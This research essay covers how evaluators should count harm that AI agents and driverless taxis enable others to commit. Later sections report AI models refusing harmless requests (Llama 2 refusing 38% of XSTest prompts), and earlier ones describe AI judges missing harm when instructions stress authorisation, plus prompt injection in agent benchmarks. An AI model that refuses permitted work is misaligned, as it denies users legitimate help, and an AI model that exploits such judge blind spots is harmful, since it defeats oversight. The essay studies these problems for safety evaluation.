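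A product can also make a crime worse without making it more likely. In one California case quoted by the Judicial Council of California, a person threw concrete at a truck whose windscreen was allegedly defective in design. An appeals court said the jury should not have received the instruction about foreseeable opportunities for crime, because the attacker had not thrown the concrete to take advantage of the windscreen. Similarly, a taxi window that breaks too easily could turn a threat into an injury, even if the attacker knew nothing about the glass.

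A court's decision about who has to pay need not settle what anyone ought to do. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) limit their analysis of responsibility for other people's wrongs to tort law, and keep moral duties separate. Some legal rules exclude harm that other people cause deliberately. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, report that Chinese guidelines make testers responsible for damage their vehicles cause on public roads, unless the testers can prove that the cause was a third party's intentional act or an event beyond anyone's control. That may be a fair rule for compensation, but using it to score safety evaluations would leave out most of the harm that agents enable other people to commit.

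### Doing harm and enabling it

Philosophers make a more general version of the developer's objection, based on the difference between doing harm and enabling it. In 1967 Philippa Foot described enabling as removing an obstacle that holds back a train of events, as when someone opens a door and lets an animal out. She distinguished this from failing to prevent harm that is already on its way.

A company that takes the driver out of a taxi removes an obstacle in Foot's sense. The tenancy agent fits her description less well because it gives the landlord a tool. Both cases count as enabled harm here because each may make a crime easier. Traynor made a related point about the parked car, which "could harm no one" until the thief took it.

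It may also matter who provided the protection. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that someone who has been holding back a danger through their own continuing effort may only be letting harm happen if they stop, while a stranger who removes the same protection does something closer to causing it. A taxi company pays for its drivers, so withdrawing them looks more like letting harm happen. But the company also invites passengers into the car, and they may reasonably expect some protection there.

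Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than enabling someone else to do the same amount. Others judge actions only by their results and give the distinction no weight in itself. An evaluator can count both kinds of harm without settling this dispute, because the victim suffers the same loss either way. If the evaluator reports the two separately, readers who regard enabled harm as half as bad can apply that weight themselves, which they can't do with a combined score.

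### Whose wrongdoing and whose losses the benchmarks count

OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes people who do wrong. Its 150 runs are split equally among deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. Only the prompt injection runs involve a wrongdoing outsider, who always acts by planting instructions in something the agent reads. None of these outsiders threatens a user or exploits an agent that is working properly. The landlord is a user who means harm, but his request looks honest, so a judge has little evidence of his intent.

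OS-Harm's own AI judge often missed even the misuse it was designed to find. Setia and colleagues reproduced its published results and compared them with labels from human reviewers. The judge missed 15 of the 41 misuse runs that the reviewers had labelled harmful, and 22 of 61 across all three categories.

Scoring rules also differ in whose losses they count. Zhang and Jiang, who want benchmarks to pay more attention to the agent's owner, define owner-harm in two parts. The owner must end up worse off,

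*U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀)

and at least one of the agent's actions must have helped cause the change. Here *U* measures how good a situation is for the owner, *s*₀ is the situation before the agent acts, and *s*′ is the situation afterwards. The definition doesn't require the agent to be at fault, and it includes harm that an attacker brings about by manipulating the agent.

Evaluators could apply the same test to everyone in a scenario. In the tenancy case, the document service gains a fee, the landlord gains six deposits and each applicant loses one. An evaluator who checked only the owner's position would record a small profit. The definition also allows distant causes, so evaluators still need a baseline to avoid counting everything that followed from the agent's work.

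Zhang and Jiang's evidence for a gap in safety testing is mixed. Their filter for blocking harmful actions caught all 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm without a false alarm, but only 4 of 27 prompt injection tasks in AgentDojo (14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 32.5%). The AgentDojo tasks are also an imperfect test of harm to owners, because the victim is often the person the agent works for, who may be a user rather than an owner.

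Results from an ordinary language model suggest that harm to owners is no harder to recognise than other harm. Zhang and Jiang asked the model, without special rules, whether each action was harmful. It caught 62.7% of the AgentHarm tasks and 59.3% of the AgentDojo ones. They conclude that their filter did badly because they had based its rules on the tools in AgentHarm, such as system commands, and the rules didn't work for sending money or email.

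They also wrote 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios about owners. The filter caught 75.3% of the harmful ones, and 85.3% with an extra check of files and sequences of actions. They describe these results as diagnostic because they wrote the scenarios after tuning the filter and one researcher labelled all the scenarios alone.

The claim of neglect is also somewhat too strong. Zhang and Jiang compare their eight types of owner-harm with four existing benchmarks and risk lists. By their own assessment, at least one of these fully covers six of the types. None covers leaks of sensitive business relationships, such as a client list. An evaluator can't test for such leaks without knowing whom the owner trusts, and Zhang and Jiang sensibly recommend that benchmarks include this information. For enabled harm, a scenario should also state what people other than the owner could lose.

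### What two judges catch and what they get wrong

Even a good scoring rule depends on the evidence a judge can see. When Setia and colleagues compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that inspected the computer, the results varied between the three test collections. The table covers the 127 harms on which both judges reached a verdict:

| Test collection | Harms | Caught from the trajectory | Caught from the computer | Caught by at least one |
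|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system tasks | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Browser tasks | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| All | 127 | 60% | 78% | 86% |

The browser result looks better than it was because the table leaves out the 26 of 75 browser runs on which the judge that inspected the computer gave no verdict.

The judges missed different things. In eight of the ten cases that only the trajectory judge caught, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but had not changed the computer, so the judge that inspected the computer had nothing to find. That judge could also miss a deletion, because it had no earlier copy to show that the file had existed.

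A single judge with both kinds of evidence caught only 69% of the OS-Harm cases, compared with 77% for the two separate judges. It also investigated less, apparently because it already had an account of what happened. On the OS-Harm runs, it used its tools 12.6 times on average, while the judge without the trajectory used them 24.1 times.

The wording of a task may also influence a judge. Setia and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the agent's main action and its result the same. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the agent had to confirm that it had complied, and 1 of 6 when the instructions also stressed that the work was authorised. The judge that inspected the computer caught all 6 both times. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but the risk is serious because a dishonest user writes the instructions.

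Using both judges produces more false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge wrongly reported harm 6 times and the other judge 14 times. At least one of them did so in 15 runs. Adding the second judge therefore caught 6 more harms in this collection but also produced 9 more false alarms.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem if harm were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful and the judges perform as they did on OS-Harm. Together they would catch 77 of the harmful runs and wrongly flag about 1,730 harmless ones, so only about 4% of their warnings would be correct. The trajectory judge alone would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 690. Setia and colleagues recommend running their method once on a set of tests, to find harms that the existing checks miss and write cheaper checks for them. They don't propose it for continuous monitoring.

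### Harm that happens after the test ends

A judge that inspects the computer sees only its state at that moment. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, which involved secretly recording what someone typed, the harm had not yet taken effect when the judge looked, and neither judge caught it. A later inspection might have caught it, because the evidence would eventually have been on the machine.

The tenancy fraud is harder to catch because nobody has lost money when the agent finishes the agreement. The landlord then emails the applicants from another account, and they send their deposits to a bank the judge can't see.

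Evaluators can keep a simulation running after the agent's work is done. The landlord and the applicants would carry on for a simulated month, and the judge would check their pretend bank accounts at the end. The same run might then have three different results:

| When the judge checks | Own-error harm | Deposits lost |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent finishes | None | 0 |
| After three days | None | 2 |
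| After a month | None | 6 |

Evaluators should decide before the test how long to watch for harm, and publish that period with the result. Real fraud cases could guide the choice, for example by showing how long dishonest landlords usually take to collect deposits. Too short a period would miss harm, while a longer one costs more to run and makes the result depend more on how realistically the simulated people behave.

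Once an agent is in use, a company can look for later harm in complaints, police enquiries and refund claims, and trace these back to the agent's earlier work. It will miss cases where the victim doesn't know an agent was involved. For example, an applicant who loses a deposit has no reason to contact the service that wrote the agreement.

Safety tests of driverless taxis have the same problem. If strangers follow a taxi to a passenger's home and leave when she goes inside, a test that measures only how long they were within reach of her will record little or no harm. But they now know where she lives and might come back the following week.

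## Calculating how much harm a deployment adds

Evaluators who have counted every enabled harm, including those that came to light weeks later, still have to subtract what would have happened anyway. Strangers robbed taxi passengers long before cars could drive themselves, and dishonest landlords managed without software agents. The calculation is

*H* = Σₖ *s*ₖ(*N*₁*p*₁ₖ − *N*₀*p*₀ₖ)

Here *H* is the added harm. The sum runs over types of harm *k*, such as robbery by an outsider or assault by a driver, and *s*ₖ is the severity of one harm of that type. *N* is the exposure, such as the number of passenger trips, and *p* is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the deployment. If *H* is negative, the deployment prevents more harm than it adds.

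The formula gives each type of harm a fixed severity. If a deployment makes a crime worse without making it more common, evaluators should split that type of harm in two, for example into robberies with and without an injury.

### Where the numbers could come from

Exposure with the deployment, *N*₁, is the easiest term to find if the operator discloses it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, based on state data. Trips are a better unit than miles because nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives there are without a passenger.

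The rate with the deployment, *p*₁, comes from incident records. The rate without it, *p*₀, might come from services that still have drivers. The US Government Accountability Office's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) gives company figures for 2021 and 2022 that work out to about 1 serious sexual assault per million Uber trips and 1.6 to 1.9 per million Lyft trips.

There is no such figure for strangers who rob passengers. The Los Angeles police codes that GAO used identify assaults on drivers and assaults by ride-hailing drivers, so a passenger robbed by a man at the window would not show up in them. Officers don't have to fill in these codes, and the department stopped publishing them when it changed its computer system in 2024.

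*N*₀ is the hardest term, because nobody can observe the trips people would have taken if the service had never launched.

### A worked example

Suppose that taxis with human drivers make one million trips a year in a city, and that passengers suffer 4 assaults by drivers and 1 by an outsider. A company then replaces all these taxis with driverless ones. Assaults by drivers fall to 0 and assaults by outsiders rise to 3 per million trips. For now, every assault has a severity of 1.

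Attacks by outsiders have tripled, but the total rate has fallen from 5 to 3 per million trips. If driverless rides are cheaper and people take two million of them, passengers suffer 6 assaults a year, one more than before. Splitting the change in two shows why:

*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀ = *N*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)*p*₁ = −2 + 3 = 1

Removing the drivers prevented two assaults on the original million trips, and the extra million trips brought three more.

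Each figure answers a different question:

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| Does the lack of a driver encourage outsiders to attack? | Attacks by outsiders rise from 1 to 3 per million trips |
| Is a passenger safer on a given trip? | All assaults fall from 5 to 3 per million trips |
| How many assaults happen in the city's taxis? | The total rises from 5 to 6 a year |
| Does the service add harm to the city? | 6, minus the 5 from before, minus any assaults people would have suffered if they had not taken the extra trips |

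A company could truthfully advertise "two more per million trips" while its critics quoted "tripled", which sounds worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Safety rules can be ambiguous in the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The invented taxis would pass if the regulator looked at all assaults per trip, but fail if it looked only at attacks by outsiders or at the yearly total.

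### What people would have done instead

Whether the service adds assaults depends on what the passengers would have done instead of taking the extra million trips. If they would have stayed safely at home, the service adds one assault a year. If they would have walked, and walkers suffer 2 assaults per million journeys, the city would have had 7 assaults a year without the service and has 6 with it.

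*The Deterrent Effect of Ride-Sharing on Sexual Assault* applies routine activity theory to Uber and argues that a reliable ride home makes a person a less suitable target. INFORMS's *New Research Shows Ridesharing Services Reduce Sexual Assault* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports a 6.3% reduction in rapes after Uber entered a city. An evaluator who counted only assaults inside Uber cars would have missed this reduction. A driverless service might bring a similar benefit if it reaches people who had no safe way home, but probably a smaller one where it mainly replaces other taxis.

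### The same sum for a software agent

Evaluators of software agents can count attempts instead of trips. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies four numbers: how many people carry out a type of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The product of the first two is *N*, the third is *p*, and the fourth is *s*.

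Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £1,000. The yearly loss is £200,000. If an agent lets each fraudster make 50 attempts and nothing else changes, the loss rises to £1 million, so the added harm is £800,000. A randomised uplift trial that measured only success per attempt would find no effect.

The same paper therefore separates three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift raises the chance of success, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift lets attackers go after larger or better-defended victims. Most inputs are expert estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. That range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the true total can still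 fall outside it if they all share a mistaken belief about criminals.

The baseline in both papers is attackers who make little or no use of AI. Other developers choose different baselines, such as human performance or their competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company's baseline includes the risk it expects from its rivals' next models, all of them can behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

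### When no attack has happened yet

A new service may have no attacks on record, and its operator may be tempted to report a rate of zero. If the chance of an attack on each trip is *p* and the trips are independent, the chance of *n* trips without an attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

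The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

A million trips without an attack therefore give a 95% upper limit of 3 attacks per million trips, which is the total rate for driverless taxis in the worked example. After 100,000 trips without an attack, the limit is 30 per million, so a pilot of that size could not show that the service was safer than taxis with drivers.

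The limit is easy to misuse because it is the highest plausible rate, and the best estimate is usually much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. For a new robotaxi service, that might include the attack rate of a similar service elsewhere.

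*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that adding up several limits makes the error worse, because the pessimism accumulates. Suppose an evaluator has seen none of ten types of crime in a million trips. The limit for each type is 3 per million, so the ten limits add up to 30 per million. But the evaluator has also seen no crimes of the ten types combined, so the limit for all ten together is still 3 per million.

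Trips may also not be independent. If one gang is responsible for most attacks in a city, a clean record may only mean that the gang hasn't started targeting driverless taxis. And if victims report a share *r* of attacks, a record with no reports gives a limit of 3/(*rn*). For example, if they report a quarter of attacks, a million trips with no reports give a limit of 12 attacks per million trips.

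Even when attacks occur, comparing two low rates takes many trips. If an evaluator counted 1 attack by an outsider in a million trips with drivers and 3 in a million without, chance could easily explain the difference. The evaluator would need roughly eight or nine million trips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true tripling from 1 to 3 per million at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo completes that many trips in California in about six months, but a smaller operator might need years.

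### Crimes that victims don't report

The US government estimates unreported crime by asking a large sample of people whether they have been victims. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, report that the police learned of 48% of violent crimes in 2024, including 73% of robberies and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

Such differences can reverse a comparison. In the worked example, suppose all assaults by drivers are sexual and a quarter of victims report them, while all attacks by outsiders are robberies and three quarters of victims report them. The recorded rate is then 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75, or 1.75 per million trips, with drivers and 3 × 0.75, or 2.25, without them. Removing drivers therefore raises recorded crime by 29%, even though actual crime falls by 40%.

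Evaluators can divide each recorded rate by the share that victims report, but that share is uncertain. A year earlier, Tapp and Coen's figures were 42% for robbery and 46% for sexual assault. If there had been 1,000 robberies in each year, victims would have reported 424 to the police in the first year and 734 in the second. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the 2024 figures come from about half the usual sample.

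The government gave the other half of the sample a redesigned questionnaire. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a rate of 3.2 rapes and sexual assaults per 1,000 people from the new questionnaire and 2.0 from the old one. For robbery, both produced a rate of 2.2. The gap was generally larger for crimes that more often go unreported, according to *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* (Asher, 2026).

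A taxi company could survey its own passengers, but the most serious crimes are too rare to measure this way. At 3 attacks per million trips, a survey covering 10,000 trips would probably find none. A survey would work much better for common problems, such as strangers blocking the car or banging on the window.

### How a camera raises recorded crime

A driverless taxi service may record a larger share of the crimes that occur than a service with human drivers, because its cameras and remote staff can log what they see, while a driver who assaults a passenger won't report himself. If outsiders attack 3 passengers per million trips both before and after a company installs cameras, but the share recorded rises from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 per million trips.

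Something like this may have happened in English towns in the 1990s. Sivarajasingam, Shepherd and Matthews (2003), in *Effect of urban closed circuit television on assault injury and violence detection*, compared five towns and cities that installed street cameras with five that had none, over the two years before and the two years after. They used police records and also counted people who went to hospital emergency departments after an assault:

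| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records, with cameras | 1,629 | 1,892 | +16% |
| Police records, without cameras | 1,770 | 1,880 | +6% |
| Hospital cases, with cameras | 8,194 | 7,923 | −3% |
| Hospital cases, without cameras | 9,724 | 10,817 | +11% |

The hospital figures suggest that cameras reduced injuries, perhaps because operators saw arguments start and sent the police sooner. Someone with only the police records might have concluded that cameras caused violence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise warns that cameras can increase recorded crime because the police see offences they would otherwise have missed.

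The study doesn't prove this happened. The difference between the two groups in police records was small enough to be chance, and in Eastbourne the recorded increase began about six months before the cameras were working. Hospital cases fell by more than a fifth in Peterborough but rose in Lincoln.

Evaluators can also look for outcomes that are recorded even if no victim complains. *Ridesharing and External-Cause Mortality* (Lennon, Saenz and Teltser, 2024) used death records to study the effects of ride-hailing. Deaths are hard to overlook, but attacks in taxis rarely kill anyone, so death records are of little use for measuring robbery.

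### Different passengers, places and hours

Two services can have different crime rates because they carry different people at different times. Suppose passengers suffer 1 attack per million trips by day and 6 by night, whether or not there is a driver. If a service with drivers makes 20% of its trips at night, its overall rate is 2 per million. A driverless service that makes half its trips at night has a rate of 3.5. It looks 75% more dangerous, although the two services are equally safe by day and equally safe by night.

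Location can matter just as much. In an earlier release of Waymo's crash figures, human drivers had 1.98 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.47 in San Francisco, nearly four times as many. Nobody has published equivalent figures for robberies of taxi passengers, but street crime also varies by district.

The remedy is to compare the two services' night trips in the same district, then combine the results using the same mix of trips for both. This corrects only for recorded differences. Women who fear being alone with a driver may be more likely to choose a driverless taxi. If they are also more likely to be harassed by strangers, the driverless harassment rate will include a risk they would have faced anyway.

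### Crime that moves elsewhere

A robber who attacks passengers in driverless taxis might otherwise have robbed people at a bus stop. If 3 robberies happen in driverless taxis and the same robbers commit 2 fewer at bus stops, the city has one more robbery than it would have had without the taxis. Criminologists call this shift displacement. Evaluators can allow for it by counting robberies on the surrounding streets as well as in the taxis.

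*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of efforts to control crime across fairly large areas and found that displacement was not common. This is some evidence that offenders respond to available opportunities instead of committing a fixed number of crimes wherever they can. But those efforts made crime harder, and offenders may behave differently when a new service makes it easier.

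Displacement is probably easier in software, where changing provider takes a few minutes. If a document service closes 500 fraudsters' accounts and 400 of them continue with another agent, the service will count 500 fewer fraudsters, but only 100 will have stopped. Providers could estimate how many fraudsters switch by sharing information about closed accounts, but this raises privacy problems.

### Weights that people disagree about

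So far every assault has counted the same, but few people think a rape and a stolen phone are equally bad. Suppose an assault by a driver is *w* times as bad as an attack by an outsider. On the original million trips, the harm is 4*w* + 1 with drivers and 3 without them, so removing the drivers reduces harm if *w* is more than 0.5. If trips double, the harm without drivers is 6, so removing them reduces harm only if *w* is more than 1.25.

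This is more useful than a single score, because readers can disagree about whether *w* is 2 or 20 and still agree on the conclusion. Both values are above 1.25. The exact number matters only to readers who think the two kinds of attack are about equally bad, or that outsiders' attacks are worse.

Severity weights matter most when minor incidents far outnumber serious ones. According to figures GAO collected, Lyft received 1,752 reports of the most serious types of sexual assault in 2021 and 2022, and 75,693 reports of other incidents, mostly misconduct such as staring or explicit comments. The two groups account for equal harm if a lesser incident is about one forty-third as bad as a serious one. At a hundredth as bad, the serious incidents account for most of the harm, while at a tenth, the lesser ones account for more than four times as much harm as the serious ones.

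The more common incidents are also the hardest to count. Uber told GAO that it is less confident in how it classifies the less serious categories because they are more subjective. Evaluators should therefore publish the unweighted count for each type of incident.

### Three ways to estimate the baseline

Randomly choosing which cities get driverless taxis would give the best estimate of what would have happened without them, but no company is likely to agree to it. Researchers can instead use the launches that companies choose to make:

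| Design | What it compares | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | One city before and after the launch | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Matched city | The change in that city and in a similar one without the service | A hidden difference between the two cities |
| Staggered launch | Cities that have the service and cities that will get it later | Companies choosing cities where crime was already changing |

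Suppose robberies in a city rise from 100 to 120 in the year after a service launches. A before-and-after study would attribute the 20 extra robberies to the service. If robberies in a matched city without the service rose by 15% over the same period, the first city would probably have had 115 anyway, and the service may account for only 5.

*Ride-Sharing, Safer or More Dangerous for Women?* refines the before-and-after design by looking for a sudden change in monthly sexual offences across small areas of London when UberX launched in July 2013. It finds a decline, particularly in the first eight months. A sudden change is more convincing evidence of the launch's effect than a gradual one, but another event that month could also have caused it.

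Before-and-after studies are especially misleading when people act because crime is unusually high. Crime often falls after an extreme year whatever anyone does, so cameras installed after a bad year can appear to work even if they do nothing. *Surveillance cameras and crime* describes this problem and researchers' difficulty in finding suitable comparison areas. The English camera study also had trouble because so many towns already had cameras.

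A staggered design makes coincidence a less likely explanation. If one city gets the service in 2024 and another in 2026, the second can serve as a comparison for the first in 2025. One national event can't explain changes that follow launches on different dates. *The Deterrent Effect of Ride-Sharing on Sexual Assault* used this design to study Uber's arrival in American cities between 2005 and 2017. *Ride-sharing and Crime* (2025) did the same for Uber and Lyft and found a modest fall in overall crime, including car theft and vandalism, but inconsistent results for assault and robbery. These studies measure what happens when a city gains many cars with drivers, so they can't show the effect of removing the drivers.

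No published study seems to have applied any of the three designs to crime around driverless taxis. The nearest case is perhaps shared electric scooters, which also stand unattended on the street. According to the American Marketing Association's *E-Scooters Lead to Increased Rideshares—and Crime*, their arrival increased crime and led to 15.7% more ride-hailing trips. Unlike a driverless taxi, however, a parked scooter has no passenger to protect and did not replace a human driver.

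Applying the Uber studies' method to citywide crime figures would probably not work. GAO found 424 assaults related to ride-hailing and taxis in Los Angeles police data for 2021 to 2023, about 0.2% of the city's recorded assaults. Even if such assaults tripled, the city's total would rise by less than half a percent, and ordinary variation would hide the increase.

Researchers would need records of attacks on passengers, sorted by type of attacker and beginning well before a launch. Ride-hailing and taxi companies could start keeping these records now in cities that do not yet have driverless taxis.

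## What preventing wrongdoing costs in privacy and usefulness

If an evaluation counted only the wrongdoing a deployment prevents, a service could get a perfect score by refusing every customer. A taxi company could prevent all attacks on its passengers by carrying none, and a document service could stop the fraudulent landlord by refusing to write tenancy agreements for anyone.

Real companies won't go that far, but smaller steps in that direction also improve the score. Suppose 10,000 customers ask for a tenancy agreement and five of them plan a fraud. If the service asks for proof of ownership, it might stop three frauds and lose 200 honest customers who can't find the papers. If it refuses everyone, it gets a better score because it stops all five frauds, even though it loses all 9,995 honest customers.

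The score favours surveillance in driverless taxis. Some monitoring is hard to avoid, because cameras and remote staff have to do part of the missing driver's work. But the score sets no limit on monitoring, since one more camera may always catch one more robber, and the score doesn't fall when staff watch an innocent passenger crying on the way home.

### A toy gun in San Mateo

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, California, that two passengers appeared drunk and were firing what looked like a gun out of the window. According to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), the representative had seen them on the interior camera and described a black firearm that recoiled. The passengers were passing it back and forth and hiding it from passers-by.

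Waymo told the passengers that the car had a fault and stopped it in a shopping centre car park. A police video described in 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens* shows several officers approaching with guns drawn. They found two 15-year-old boys, an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft water beads. The police released the boys to their parents and asked Waymo for the interior video to help decide whether to seek charges.

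It isn't clear whether software or a person first detected the boys' behaviour. According to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), the police said Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response. *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (The Next Web, 2026) credits the car's remote monitors. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that Waymo did not answer when asked how it had learned of the behaviour. An evaluator would need to know, because software that scans every cabin makes different mistakes, and monitors far more people, than an employee who checks one cabin after a complaint.

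The alarm was also only partly false. There was no firearm, but the boys were shooting beads at the street from a moving car, and the police say the beads can be dangerous when they dry out and harden. A form that allowed only "true alarm" or "false alarm" would leave out these details, so evaluators should record what staff reported separately from what the police found.

Wrongly reporting a gun is dangerous because armed officers may shoot someone who reaches for a toy. The police say the boys could have left the car at any time, but the boys had no reason to expect armed officers. If an officer had shot one of them, the deployment's safety measure would have helped cause the shooting.

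### A loaded rifle in San Francisco

Two months later, just before 4 a.m. on 3 September, San Francisco police stopped a Waymo after a tip from the company and arrested two passengers under 18. This time the gun was real. Police found a loaded AR-style ghost gun, a rifle with no serial number, along with mace and suspected marijuana. According to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*, which relays a local news report, the company had seen the passengers handling the rifle. It is unclear whether anyone knew it was loaded before police searched the car.

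If staff had ignored every possible gun after the embarrassment in San Mateo, they would have ignored this one. But nobody has said whether the two passengers meant to shoot anyone, so an evaluator can record a seized weapon but not a prevented shooting. The two cases also don't establish a 50% error rate, because the company doesn't normally disclose cases in which staff decide not to call the police.

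### What the company may watch and keep

Waymo says in its published policy that its support team may review video in some circumstances, such as after someone reports a problem, and may watch live "in more urgent circumstances". The company says it uses the interior cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost property and help in emergencies, and that it doesn't use facial recognition to identify people. It may share data with the police to meet legal requirements or to protect someone's safety. None of these statements defines what counts as urgent.

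Most of the objections Neuman collected concern consent and later use. Alessandro Acquisti of the MIT Sloan School of Management points out that laws already govern when carriers must report or protect people. He worries that companies could use such duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately, for unspecified purposes. He also doubts that passengers understand how a company will use the recordings. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says that being alone in a car "makes you think it's private".

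The security researcher Bruce Schneier defends some monitoring of passengers, comparing in-car cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the rear-view mirror. He notes that many Uber cars have a camera pointed at the back seat. The comparison works for watching, since few passengers would object to a driver who noticed a gun. It works less well for recording, because a driver forgets most passengers by the next morning, while a company can store a video, search it years later and give it to someone else.

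Figures on how often this happens are hard to interpret. Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of them. But that total covers all of Google's platforms, so the number of requests about taxi passengers could be tiny.

The cars also film bystanders, who haven't agreed to be recorded. Los Angeles police used a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run in their investigation, which was useful, but critics objected that the police were treating the fleet as a mobile surveillance system. In another case, a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo with stolen clothes. Investigators sought account data and video, but the evidence failed to identify a suspect, according to CyberGuy's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*. Evaluations should therefore not measure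 protection by how much data a company collects.

### Sleeping passengers and the emergency services

The best public figures on needless alarms concern passengers who fall asleep in robotaxis. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a six-minute ride. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

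A taxi driver would have shaken the sleeping passenger awake, but remote staff can't, and company rules often require them to call 911 if a passenger doesn't respond. In Austin, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing.

Austin's emergency medical service recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Its commander, Roger Patterson, said in TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco officials would not give a number.

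It would be unfair to call the other 97% mistakes, because someone who doesn't respond may be dying and the assistant can't tell from a camera. But each call occupies a crew that somebody else may need. The company doesn't bear that burden, and an evaluator who looked only at the passenger would miss it.

The Los Angeles case also shows that a system can raise needless alarms and still be slow. If the man had been having a heart attack, help after an hour would probably have come too late. A company could reduce both problems by sending a nearby worker to knock on the window after a minute or two, and calling 911 at once if the passenger looks ill.

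### Why most alarms can be false

Cabin alarms, like the warnings of an AI judge, are mostly false when real threats are rare. Suppose passengers take a million trips, and a stranger or fellow passenger seriously threatens someone on ten of them. Software that monitors the cabins detects 90% of the threats and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of the other trips:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
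| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No threat | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could raise no more than 9 false ones in the million trips, or about one in every 111,000 trips.

Whether to call the police depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *B* the benefit of a call when it is, and *C* the cost of a needless call. Calling is worthwhile when

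*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a justified call does 20 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the probability *p* that a call is justified has to be above 1/21, or 4.8%. Calling the police on every alarm would fall far short of that.

Human review can fix that. If staff look at each alarm and dismiss 98% of the false ones, but also one real one, they pass on 8 real alarms and 20 false ones. That raises *p* to 29%, so calling makes sense. But staff have then looked into the cars of 1,000 groups of passengers who were doing nothing wrong. Review also takes time, which the passenger in a real attack may not have.

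### When software agents refuse honest customers

A software agent can help prevent wrongdoing by refusing requests, but it may also refuse harmless ones. XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The model Llama 2 refused 38% of the prompts outright.

Developers have since reported much lower rates. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, against a large set of artificial jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic. Reporting both rates is good practice, because classifiers could stop every jailbreak by blocking everything.

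A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 50,000 refusals in every 100 million requests, though some of those refusals will have been correct. The average also doesn't show that refusals fall more on people such as security testers and biology teachers, who ask about dangerous subjects much more often than people who want a recipe.

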